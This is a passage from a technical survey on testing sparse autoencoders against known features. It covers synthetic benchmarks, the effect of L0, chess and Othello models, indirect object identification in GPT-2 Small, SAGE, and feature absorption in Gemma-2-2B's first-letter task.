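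When Korznikov and colleagues moved to real activations and compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, TopK lost its advantage. They concluded that its earlier success came from the simplicity of the synthetic data, and they do not recommend TopK SAEs based on the synthetic results.

### What a wrong L0 does

With a real model, researchers have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are active. They usually train SAEs at several values and plot reconstruction error against L0, treating any reasonably low value as acceptable and a lower curve as a sign of a better SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that both assumptions can be false.

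Their smallest experiment has five features at right angles to each other, each present 40% of the time, so that two are active on average. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started training from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8. The SAE moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0. This component was negative when feature 0 tended to occur without the others, and absent when the features were uncorrelated.

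The negative case is worrying for language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter because texts about one seldom mention the other.

Their proof that the reconstruction error itself causes the mixing uses two features and one active latent. A similar invented example shows how this happens. Let u and v be two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Suppose u occurs alone on 20% of inputs, v alone on 20%, both on 40%, and neither on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its two latents point along u and v, it reconstructs everything except the inputs with both features, where it misses one of them at a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the second latent instead points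 halfway between u and v, the SAE reconstructs the inputs with both features perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on v alone. The average error is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a quarter of the error with the correct directions.

The effect is also large with more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a set of 50 correlated features with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built by hand from the 50 true directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Anyone comparing the two on the usual plot would choose the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

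Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, the SAE learned some mixtures but also many correct latents, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training still learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Starting high therefore seems safer when the right L0 is unknown.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the SAE. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best results came near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Even then, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

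To find a suitable L0 without an answer key, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how similar the decoder directions are to each other. If many latents contain a piece of the same common feature, their directions should overlap more. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c = (2 / (M(M − 1))) × Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|, over all pairs i < j,

where M is the number of latents. In the experiment with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0.

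They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model. As L0 fell below about 200, c rose sharply. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also gave the best results on more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents. Since L0 values under 100 are common in Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAEs, they conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

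Synthetic experiments give strong evidence that a low L0 can corrupt an SAE, but the evidence that most published SAEs have this problem is weaker. It comes from a few layers of two small models and relies on proxy metrics, namely the similarity measure and the classification tasks. For one Gemma layer, c was nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to pick an exact one. There may not even be an exact value to pick, since at an L0 of 750 in another Gemma layer they saw signs that some latents fired too often and others too rarely.

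Even the correct L0 would not solve every problem. No feature in these experiments requires another to be present. In the example of animals and dogs, where one does, training at the true L0 of 0.14 would still not favor the right dictionary over the wrong one.

### Adding hierarchy at scale

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a standard synthetic dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, partly to include such dependencies. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent fires, as "dog" requires "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, and a feature fires more strongly when its parent does. Weaker correlations exist between features across the whole set, and how often features fire ranges from 40% for common ones to 0.05% for rare ones. About 34 features are active at once.

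They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they assume that an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. Even an SAE with a perfect MCC would therefore have no latent for 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

The Matching Pursuit SAE, one of the five designs tested, has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Because each choice takes the earlier ones into account, this method can describe an activation more accurately than an encoder that computes every latent in one step.

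Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came between them and were close to each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison with different frequencies, correlations and depths of hierarchy, and Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. (When they made the strengths of features vary a great deal, the original L1 design had the best MCC, for reasons they could not explain.)

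In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, as expected of a harder problem. Matching Pursuit explained more, which would have looked like an improvement to a researcher who had only the reconstruction score, but its MCC and F1 fell. It had apparently learned to exploit the accidental overlaps between directions.

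No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88. Probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the same activations, with labels for when each feature fired, averaged 0.974, so the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features. But the comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers chose the best firing threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing at any value above zero. They also tested the probes on the 4,096 most common features, while they scored each latent on whichever feature it most resembled. Some of the gap might close if the latents had tuned thresholds too.

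The ranking of the SAEs is less settled than these results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own four designs on SynthSAEBench, at two values of L0, and measured the average nearest match for each true feature:

| SAE | Recovery at L0 = 20 | Recovery at L0 = 100 | Explained variance at L0 = 20 | Explained variance at L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
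| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Here the Matryoshka SAE ranks last on recovery. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test a plain TopK SAE, they used one-to-one matching, and they gave their Matryoshka SAE an extra training term to reduce the dead latents that had hurt its results at low L0. One team may also have trained its SAEs better than the other. So even when the features are known, studies can rank SAE designs differently.

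Explained variance roughly picked out the better SAEs in this table, which complicates the case against reconstruction. At an L0 of 20, it ranks the SAEs in the same order as recovery does, and at 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap places, by tiny margins. But it was a poor guide to how good the SAEs were. A BatchTopK SAE that explained 80% of the variance had an average similarity of only 0.32 to the true features. All four kinds of SAE also did better at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although the true value is 34. This fits the finding that an L0 that is too low does more harm than one that is too high.

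### From synthetic data to language models

All these experiments assume the linear representation hypothesis, which may not hold for every feature of a real model, as the circular representation of weekdays suggests. A critic could say that the results are evidence about the data generator and not about language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the assumption makes the test easier to pass. SAEs represent data as sparse sums of directions, so an SAE that fails on data made entirely of such sums is unlikely to work on data that may not be. They also use the result to counter a common excuse for SAEs' poor performance on language models, that the models' features are not really linear. The features in SynthSAEBench are linear, and SAEs still do badly. Korznikov and colleagues similarly defend their own simplification, that features occur independently, by saying that a more realistic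 setting would only be harder.

This argument works well against the general claim that good reconstruction at low L0 shows that an SAE has found the true features. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and there are now several. It doesn't follow that SAEs have recovered only 9% of the features in Gemma, or that the problem lies in the SAEs rather than the linear representation hypothesis, since both could be at fault.

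The argument also assumes that the synthetic task is easier than the real one in every way that matters, which is doubtful. Random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need around a billion features to have the same overlap. If Gemma has far fewer, its features are easier to separate in this respect than those in either experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a language model has or how strong the correlations and hierarchies among them are, and that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include.

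Some evidence suggests that the synthetic data resemble real language-model activations, since several patterns appear in both. Matryoshka SAEs score well on tasks despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on tasks, and ordinary probes beat SAEs at classification. Raising L0 makes latents catch more cases of a concept but also fire wrongly more often. However, the language-model results are measured with proxy metrics, so the match can't show that those metrics track true features in language models.

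An SAE's success on synthetic data is less likely to carry over to other data than its failure. TopK's near-perfect recovery fell to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues made the feature frequencies unequal. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had a similar problem early on. They had developed ways to recognise the right settings without knowing the features. One was that SAEs of different sizes should agree most closely when the smaller one had the right number of latents. This worked on their synthetic data, but when they trained SAEs on a language model with 31 million parameters, the average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, and they could not tell whether any of their settings were right.

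Synthetic activations also come from a formula, so no network computes or uses their features. Researchers can use them to test whether an SAE finds the directions that were added together, but not whether it finds the variables that a trained network uses. For that, they need a real network whose variables they have good reason to think they know.

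## Chess and Othello models

A language model trained only on records of chess or Othello games comes close to having a ground-truth list of features. The records list moves and never show the board, but a program can replay the moves to work out where every piece stands. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two such models to test SAEs against labels derived from the board positions.

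Both models have eight layers and activations with 512 entries. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The chess model learned from 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. It reads each game one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

There is good evidence that both models keep track of the board. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the study, Karvonen notes that linear probes recover over 99% of the board from the activations, that researchers can use the probes' directions to intervene accurately on the models, and that there are far too many possible games to memorize. He still calls board tracking a reasonable assumption, not a guarantee. One reason for caution, recounted by Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) in *From States to Dynamics*,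 is Vafa and colleagues' finding that an Othello model trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The chess model also learned from games between people.

### Writing down the properties

A board state property is a yes-or-no question about the board that a program can answer. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues asked whether each of the 12 kinds of piece (six white and six black) stood on each of the 64 squares, which makes 768 questions. Othello has two kinds of disc, so there were 128 questions.

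They added 140 chess questions about tactics and rules, drawing on their own knowledge of the game and on earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. Twelve of these concern the whole board, such as whether the player to move is in check. The rest cover whether the opponent threatens each square and whether the player to move can legally move there. They wrote no such questions for Othello because the Othello model had learned from random play.

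The labels also had to match how the models represent the board, which is relative to the player whose turn it is. One latent fired for a knight on e2 and for a knight on e7. Karvonen and colleagues think it may represent an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. In chess they therefore took activations only at the full stop before each of White's moves. This also avoided points in the middle of a move, where the state of the board is unclear.

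The evaluation also ignored pieces on their starting squares. Few pieces have moved early in a game, so a latent that tracks only how far into the transcript the model is can predict much of the board. An SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little board information, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues more generally that you can't interpret a probe's score without knowing how well simple features of the input predict the same thing.

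### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both of the study's measures turn a latent into a detector that is on when the latent's value exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. Karvonen and colleagues tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 and reported the best score, which usually occurred when t was 0.2 or below.

Coverage asks whether each property has a latent of its own. For each property g in the list G, it takes the F1 score of the latent that detects g best, then averages these scores:

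coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ maxᵢ F1(latent i, g).

Suppose that White has a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions, and that three invented latents respond to it:

| Latent | Positions where it is on | Of these, knight on f3 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Latent 1 has the best F1, so this property contributes 0.72 to the average. Latents 2 and 3 contribute nothing.

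Board reconstruction tests whether the latents can jointly recover the board. For each board property, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that detects it with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property holds whenever any of those latents is on. Latent 1 is excluded because its precision is below 0.95. If latents 2 and 3 are never on at the same time, they predict the knight in 180 positions, 176 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.93.

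The published score applies the same rule to all the pieces and computes F1 for each position. If a position has 10 pieces away from their starting squares, and the active latents predict 9 pieces, 8 of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 10) = 0.84. The final score is the average F1 over positions.

This rule gives credit to latents that represent a configuration of several pieces, which coverage largely ignores. Latent 172 in Karvonen's post is an example. Whenever it was active, there was a 98% chance of a white knight on f3. Above half its maximum value, there was also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4. A bishop on g4 attacks a knight on f3, so the latent may represent this familiar position rather than two separate facts. Karvonen allowed such latents because chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they store patterns. The cutoff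 of 0.95 is arbitrary, as Karvonen says. An earlier study of Othello required single latents with both high precision and high recall, and found them for only 33 of 192 combinations of square and contents.

### Scores for piece locations

The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for piece locations were:

| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
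|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(Their breakdown by concept gives lower chess scores for piece locations, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and they don't explain the difference.)

SAEs scored far worse on the random networks, so the high scores depend on something the models learned. Karvonen's post reports that the neurons in one component of the Othello model also did surprisingly well without an SAE, although SAEs reconstructed the board better.

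Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of the board information. That may be right, but the reconstruction rule is crude because it discards any latent with a precision below 0.95, even if two such latents together would identify a piece exactly. A probe trained on the latents would help separate information the SAE lost from information the rule misses.

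The low coverage is harder to interpret. Coverage of 0.48 with reconstruction of 0.85 is consistent with an SAE that has many latents for configurations, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3. If the chess model represents each piece separately, the SAE has merged features that should be separate, which a sparsity penalty can cause. But if the model itself represents configurations, the SAE is faithful, and a coverage of 1 would mean it had misrepresented the model. The probes can't distinguish these cases, because a probe can detect one piece by adding up several configurations that contain it. So even in board games, where every label is correct, nobody knows what coverage a perfect SAE should get.

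Part of the shortfall for Othello may come from how coverage is calculated. Cao and colleagues reused the study's evaluation code and found that it leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. They kept this calculation to make their scores comparable with the published ones. If the published 0.52 was calculated the same way, the average over the 128 included properties is 0.78.

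### Tactics and the plus sign

Scores on the other chess questions varied widely. These are some of the scores from Karvonen and colleagues, with the last two columns for SAEs on the random network:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
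| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn advances two squares. It is rare, and no single character in the transcript shows that it is available, so 0.92 is impressive for a method trained without labels.

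The score of 0.97 for having a queen is much less impressive, since an SAE on a random network gets 0.95. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number is already a good clue. The coverage of 0.54 for being able to give check is also close to its random baseline. A latent that was always on would score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. The probe scores 0.93 on this property, so the information is in the activations, but the SAE has no good latent for it. For forks (attacks on two or more pieces at once), the probe reaches only 0.68, so the model may not represent them linearly, which could explain the SAE's low score.

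The seemingly perfect results for check have a problem that the random network didn't reveal. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, studied 30 latents that the original study had found to be perfect detectors of check. When they deleted the plus sign but left the move unchanged, the latents almost never fired, even though White was still in check.

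The model could often respond to check without the plus sign. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut transcripts off just before a plus sign, the model predicted it about 97% of the time. When they deleted the sign, the chance of a legal next move fell from about 100% to 60%, which they considered too high for a model that had lost track of the check altogether. Forcing all 30 latents to 30% of their maximum values made a king move much more likely, so the model does use these latents, but it must also have some other way of responding to check that they don't capture. Kutasov and Steinberg did this project in five days and warn of possible bugs. If the result holds, a latent can have a perfect F1 for a fact about the board while depending on a character in the text. The random-network control would miss this if the model learns in training to carry the plus sign forward to the next move.

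Neither measure penalizes latents that match no property on the list. Kutasov and Steinberg found that almost half of the SAE's latents corresponded mainly to one part of the notation, such as the character after a full stop. Zhang (2026) instead starts from the latents, using a model of Othello on a six-by-six board. For each latent, Zhang fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict when the latent fires. In the first layer, the trees reached an F1 above 0.99 for 58.1% of the latents in a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reproduces part of the model's computation. A tree can describe a latent that depends on several properties at once, but it still uses a list of properties that a person wrote.

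### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also used their measures to test a change to SAE training. Their method, *p-annealing*, replaces the usual L1 penalty with

S(z) = Σ zᵢᵖ

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and one latent at 4 costs the same as two latents at 2. At p = 0.2, the single latent costs 1.32 and the pair costs 2.30, so the penalty now favours using fewer latents. It also rises more slowly as a latent's value grows, which reduces the pressure to shrink strong activations. Training that started with a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The method therefore begins with the easier L1 problem, and it adjusts λ as p falls so that the penalty keeps roughly the same strength.

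The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents. They used standard ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They trained both kinds with and without p-annealing.

Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a fixed L1 penalty on both the usual proxy metrics and coverage. The p-annealed SAEs performed about as well as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more compute to process each activation. The study is less clear about whether p-annealing is better than gating, because it describes their coverage as comparable but also reports clear improvements from p-annealing on the new measures, even where Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss.

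SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored better on the new measures than those with 4,096, while L0 and loss recovered showed no difference. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the larger SAEs to score better because they have more capacity. But coverage uses the best latent for each property, so a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a good match. The SAEs that scored best on the new measures generally did well on the old ones too, recovering most of the loss with few active latents. Their latents also looked the most coherent when the researchers read them.

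### Later comparisons

Later researchers have used the board-game measures to compare other SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference on the chess model between Matryoshka, ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs at an L0 of 150 or less, the range where each design generally did best. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on the Othello model at an L0 of roughly 220 and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. The studies used different games and mostly different designs, but L0 may also have contributed to the different results, because designs that are nearly equal at their best settings can score very differently when a researcher fixes one L0 for all of them.

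Cao and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs could help detect illegal moves in a game, a practical task with known answers. They measured how much the activation changed from one turn to the next and gave unusually small changes a higher warning score. With the raw activations, an illegal move got a higher score than a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the latents of a Gated SAE, this rose to about 75%. Only some of the other SAE designs improved on the raw activations.

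Other papers use chess labels to choose or check a dictionary. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains SAEs on Maia-2, a chess model that covers players of different skill levels, and keeps the version whose latents best match 93 labelled concepts. It uses a separate set of concepts for its later experiments. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies coverage to a different kind of network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) combines rule-based tests with ratings by three chess players.

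Chess resembles language in some ways that Othello does not. People chose the moves, several characters make up one move, and some concepts are common while others are rare. But a chess program can compute the answers to all 908 questions about any position, and the pieces and squares never change, whereas language has an open vocabulary and words with several meanings. Karvonen's post warns that the best SAE for a game may not be the best for language. The Matryoshka result gives this warning some support, since that design stands out on some language tasks but not on chess.

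## Two English tasks with known variables

Researchers can list every variable behind a narrow task, which nobody can do for ordinary English text. If every prompt follows the same template, only a few things change between prompts, and experiments can show which of them the model uses. Researchers have closely tested SAEs on two such tasks, working out who received something and naming the first letter of a word.

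### Who gets the drink

The language model GPT-2 Small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. Three variables describe a prompt: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how GPT-2 Small does this. They traced the task to 26 attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the name and its position. Other heads use this signal to turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the end of the prompt.

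In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the three variables to build a supervised dictionary to compare with SAEs. In their ICLR version (2025), which has the same title, they kept the method, added newer kinds of SAE and came to a more favourable conclusion.

They built the dictionary by averaging. For each location in the 26 heads, they took the average activation a over all prompts where Mary is the indirect object, and subtracted the average over all prompts:

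u(object = Mary) = E[a | object = Mary] − E[a].

They did the same for every other name, for the subject, and for the two possible orders, using 20,000 prompts. The reconstruction of an activation is then

â = E[a] + u(object) + u(subject) + u(order).

Suppose activations have two dimensions and their overall average is (2, 1). The average is (5, 1) when Mary is the indirect object, (2, 3) when John is the subject, and (3, 1) when the indirect object comes first. Subtracting the overall average from each gives the directions (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and adding these directions to the overall average gives the reconstruction (6, 3). If the direction for Anna is (−1, 1), a researcher can change Mary to Anna by subtracting (3, 0) and adding (−1, 1), which gives (2, 4).

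Averaging works here because the variables are independent of each other in the prompts. For other tasks, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the directions by least squares. The choice of variables matters with either method. When the researchers described the same prompts by the first, second and third name in the sentence, the dictionary approximated the model poorly.

### Approximation

Makelov and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averages about 3.3 in GPT-2 Small. They then made two kinds of change to groups of heads that do the same job.

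The sufficiency test replaced the activation a with its reconstruction â and measured what share of the logit difference remained. The necessity test removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation plus whatever the reconstruction had missed, E[a] + (a − â). If the reconstruction contains everything relevant to the task, this should lower the logit difference as much as replacing the activation with its average. For example, if the logit difference falls from 3.3 to 0.3 with the average alone, but only to 0.9 when the missed part is kept, the necessity score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) / (3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

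The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. Makelov and colleagues compared it with task SAEs, trained only on prompts for this task, and full-distribution SAEs, trained on a large collection of web text. The 2024 version of their paper described the task SAEs' approximation as significantly worse than the supervised one but "not catastrophically bad", while the 2025 version called the task SAEs good at this test. The full-distribution SAEs did clearly worse in both versions.

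### Control

Next, the researchers tried to change one variable and leave the others alone. For example, two prompts might be identical except that one has Mary as the indirect object and the other has Anna. The researchers chose up to k latents to remove from the Mary activation or add from the Anna activation, so that the result was as close as possible to the real Anna activation. The edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the real Anna activation in place. Finding the best set of latents is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search. The search can pick different latents for each prompt, so an SAE can do well even if its latents match none of the three variables.

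Counting latents isn't enough, however. An SAE could have one latent for each combination of two names and an order, which would take about 100,000 latents. Swapping one latent would then replace the whole activation, without separating the variables at all. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The weight of latent i, with value zᵢ and decoder direction wᵢ, is

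weight(i) = (zᵢwᵢ) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖².

The weights of the active latents add up to 1, so an edit that removes a weight close to 1 has overwritten nearly everything.

| Dictionary | Training data | Result of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Task prompts with labels | Over 80% success from swapping one direction |
| Standard ReLU SAE | Task prompts | Markedly worse, and little better with more latents |
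| Gated or TopK SAE (2025 only) | Task prompts | Competitive with supervised, TopK especially |
| Standard ReLU SAE | Web text | Often 32 or more latents needed for any clear effect |
| SAE with random, fixed decoder directions | Task prompts | About as poor as the SAE trained on web text |

In the 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues tested only standard SAEs and found that they fell short of supervised dictionaries. In the 2025 version, they concluded from the Gated and TopK results that newer designs can compete with supervised dictionaries. Part of the improvement may have come from a change in how they chose which trained SAEs to test.

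The newer SAEs were trained only on the task, and the TopK SAEs used exactly three latents per activation to match the supervised dictionary's three directions. An SAE for general use would have neither advantage, and a researcher who didn't already know the variables would have no reason to choose three latents. The newer SAEs' success shows that an SAE can separate these variables without labels under favourable conditions, but most researchers use SAEs trained on general text.

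The 2025 version includes one test of TopK SAEs, a newer design, trained on general text. The model had 33 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ended "So Tim really loved both". Using supervised directions, Makelov and colleagues could change the animal so that the model ranked the new one above the other five 73% of the time, with little effect on the sport. They couldn't reproduce the full effect with the TopK SAEs, even by changing eight latents. However, a standard task SAE did well on a different GPT-2 task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17". Swapping two latents gave the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit.

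### Readable latents and missing names

Many latents also had clear meanings. Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which each latent fired with sets such as "the indirect object is Mary", "Mary is the indirect object and comes first", or a group of up to ten names. They counted a match if F1 was above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. Even the full-distribution SAEs had many matching latents, whose meanings agreed with what Kevin Wang and colleagues had found about each head. But the same SAEs did badly on control, so researchers could not necessarily use latents with clear meanings to change the model's behaviour.

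The SAEs were missing some readable latents. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many different settings on one attention head where the indirect object's name and the subject's name affect the answer by about the same amount. The best SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names as indirect object, but no SAE had one for more than 10% of the names as subject. The supervised directions for the indirect object were slightly longer than those for the subject. When the researchers shrank the indirect object's part of the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects. This suggests that SAEs can miss a variable because its part of the activations is slightly smaller, even if it affects the model's answer just as much, which the researchers call feature occlusion.

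The order of the names has only two values, but SAEs split it into ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts, and the groups had no clear meaning. SAEs trained in different runs or on different data produced similar latents more often than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting in a toy model with two clusters of points, where an SAE with many random directions had a lower loss than an SAE with one direction per cluster, even with unlimited data.

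### SAGE

Makelov and colleagues relied on an existing map of the 26 heads and trained separate SAEs for each location. Repeating both steps for every task and model would take a lot of work, so Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE to avoid that work.

To find where a model processes a variable, they take pairs of prompts that differ only in that variable. For each connection between two heads, they estimate how the logit difference would change if the activation passing through it came from the other prompt. Running the model again for every connection would be slow, so they use gradients:

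change ≈ (e′ − e) · (g + g′) / 2.

Here e and e′ are the activations from the two prompts, and g and g′ are the gradients of the logit difference with respect to those activations. The researchers average the estimate over 250 pairs, keep the strongest connections, and check these by replacing their activations with averages. They then compute supervised directions at these locations, fitting a strength for each direction instead of fixing it at one.

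Venhoff and colleagues also avoid training new SAEs by using existing ones for the residual stream. Because the residual stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, a good SAE should have latents for any important direction that a head adds to the stream. They take the latents active on the residual stream, keep those that align best with the head's output, and use least squares to find the strengths that best reproduce this output. The SAE's encoder therefore affects which latents are available but not their strengths, so an SAE that estimates strengths badly could still do well.

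On the Mary and John task, SAGE produced supervised dictionaries for GPT-2 Small that scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, with over 90% of edits succeeding. Two public SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse on every test. Editing as many as 16 of their latents mostly failed to change the subject or the order.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on a task in which the model must continue a pattern of names from earlier in the prompt. The supervised dictionaries again scored above 0.9 for approximation and 80% for edits. On Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 SAE latents worked 40–50% of the time. Changing only two worked 25% of the time for an SAE with about 65,000 latents and 5% for one with about 16,000. Larger SAEs did better on most measures.

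SAGE automates the search for locations, but a person still has to choose the variables and write the prompts. The two tasks are also very simple, so the results give little evidence about variables such as sarcasm or dishonesty, for which nobody can write a reliable template.

### Words that start with S

A language model receives each token as an entry in a list, not as a series of letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs using the task of identifying a word's first letter, which anyone can check.

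They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and took the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared the probes with SAEs of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for this model.

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, but no SAE matched the probes at detecting first letters. The latents had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best L0 varied from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that a much higher L0, around 200, was best across a wider range of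 classification tasks.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired on that word instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation.

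Chanin and colleagues then set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. That effect almost vanished when they removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing it. The model was therefore using the S direction to spell "short", but that direction came from a latent that a reader would label "short". This is feature absorption, which lowers the sparsity penalty as in the earlier example of animals and dogs.

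### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that jointly detect the letter, adding another latent only if it raises the F1 of a probe on them by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of setting every other latent to zero.
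4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

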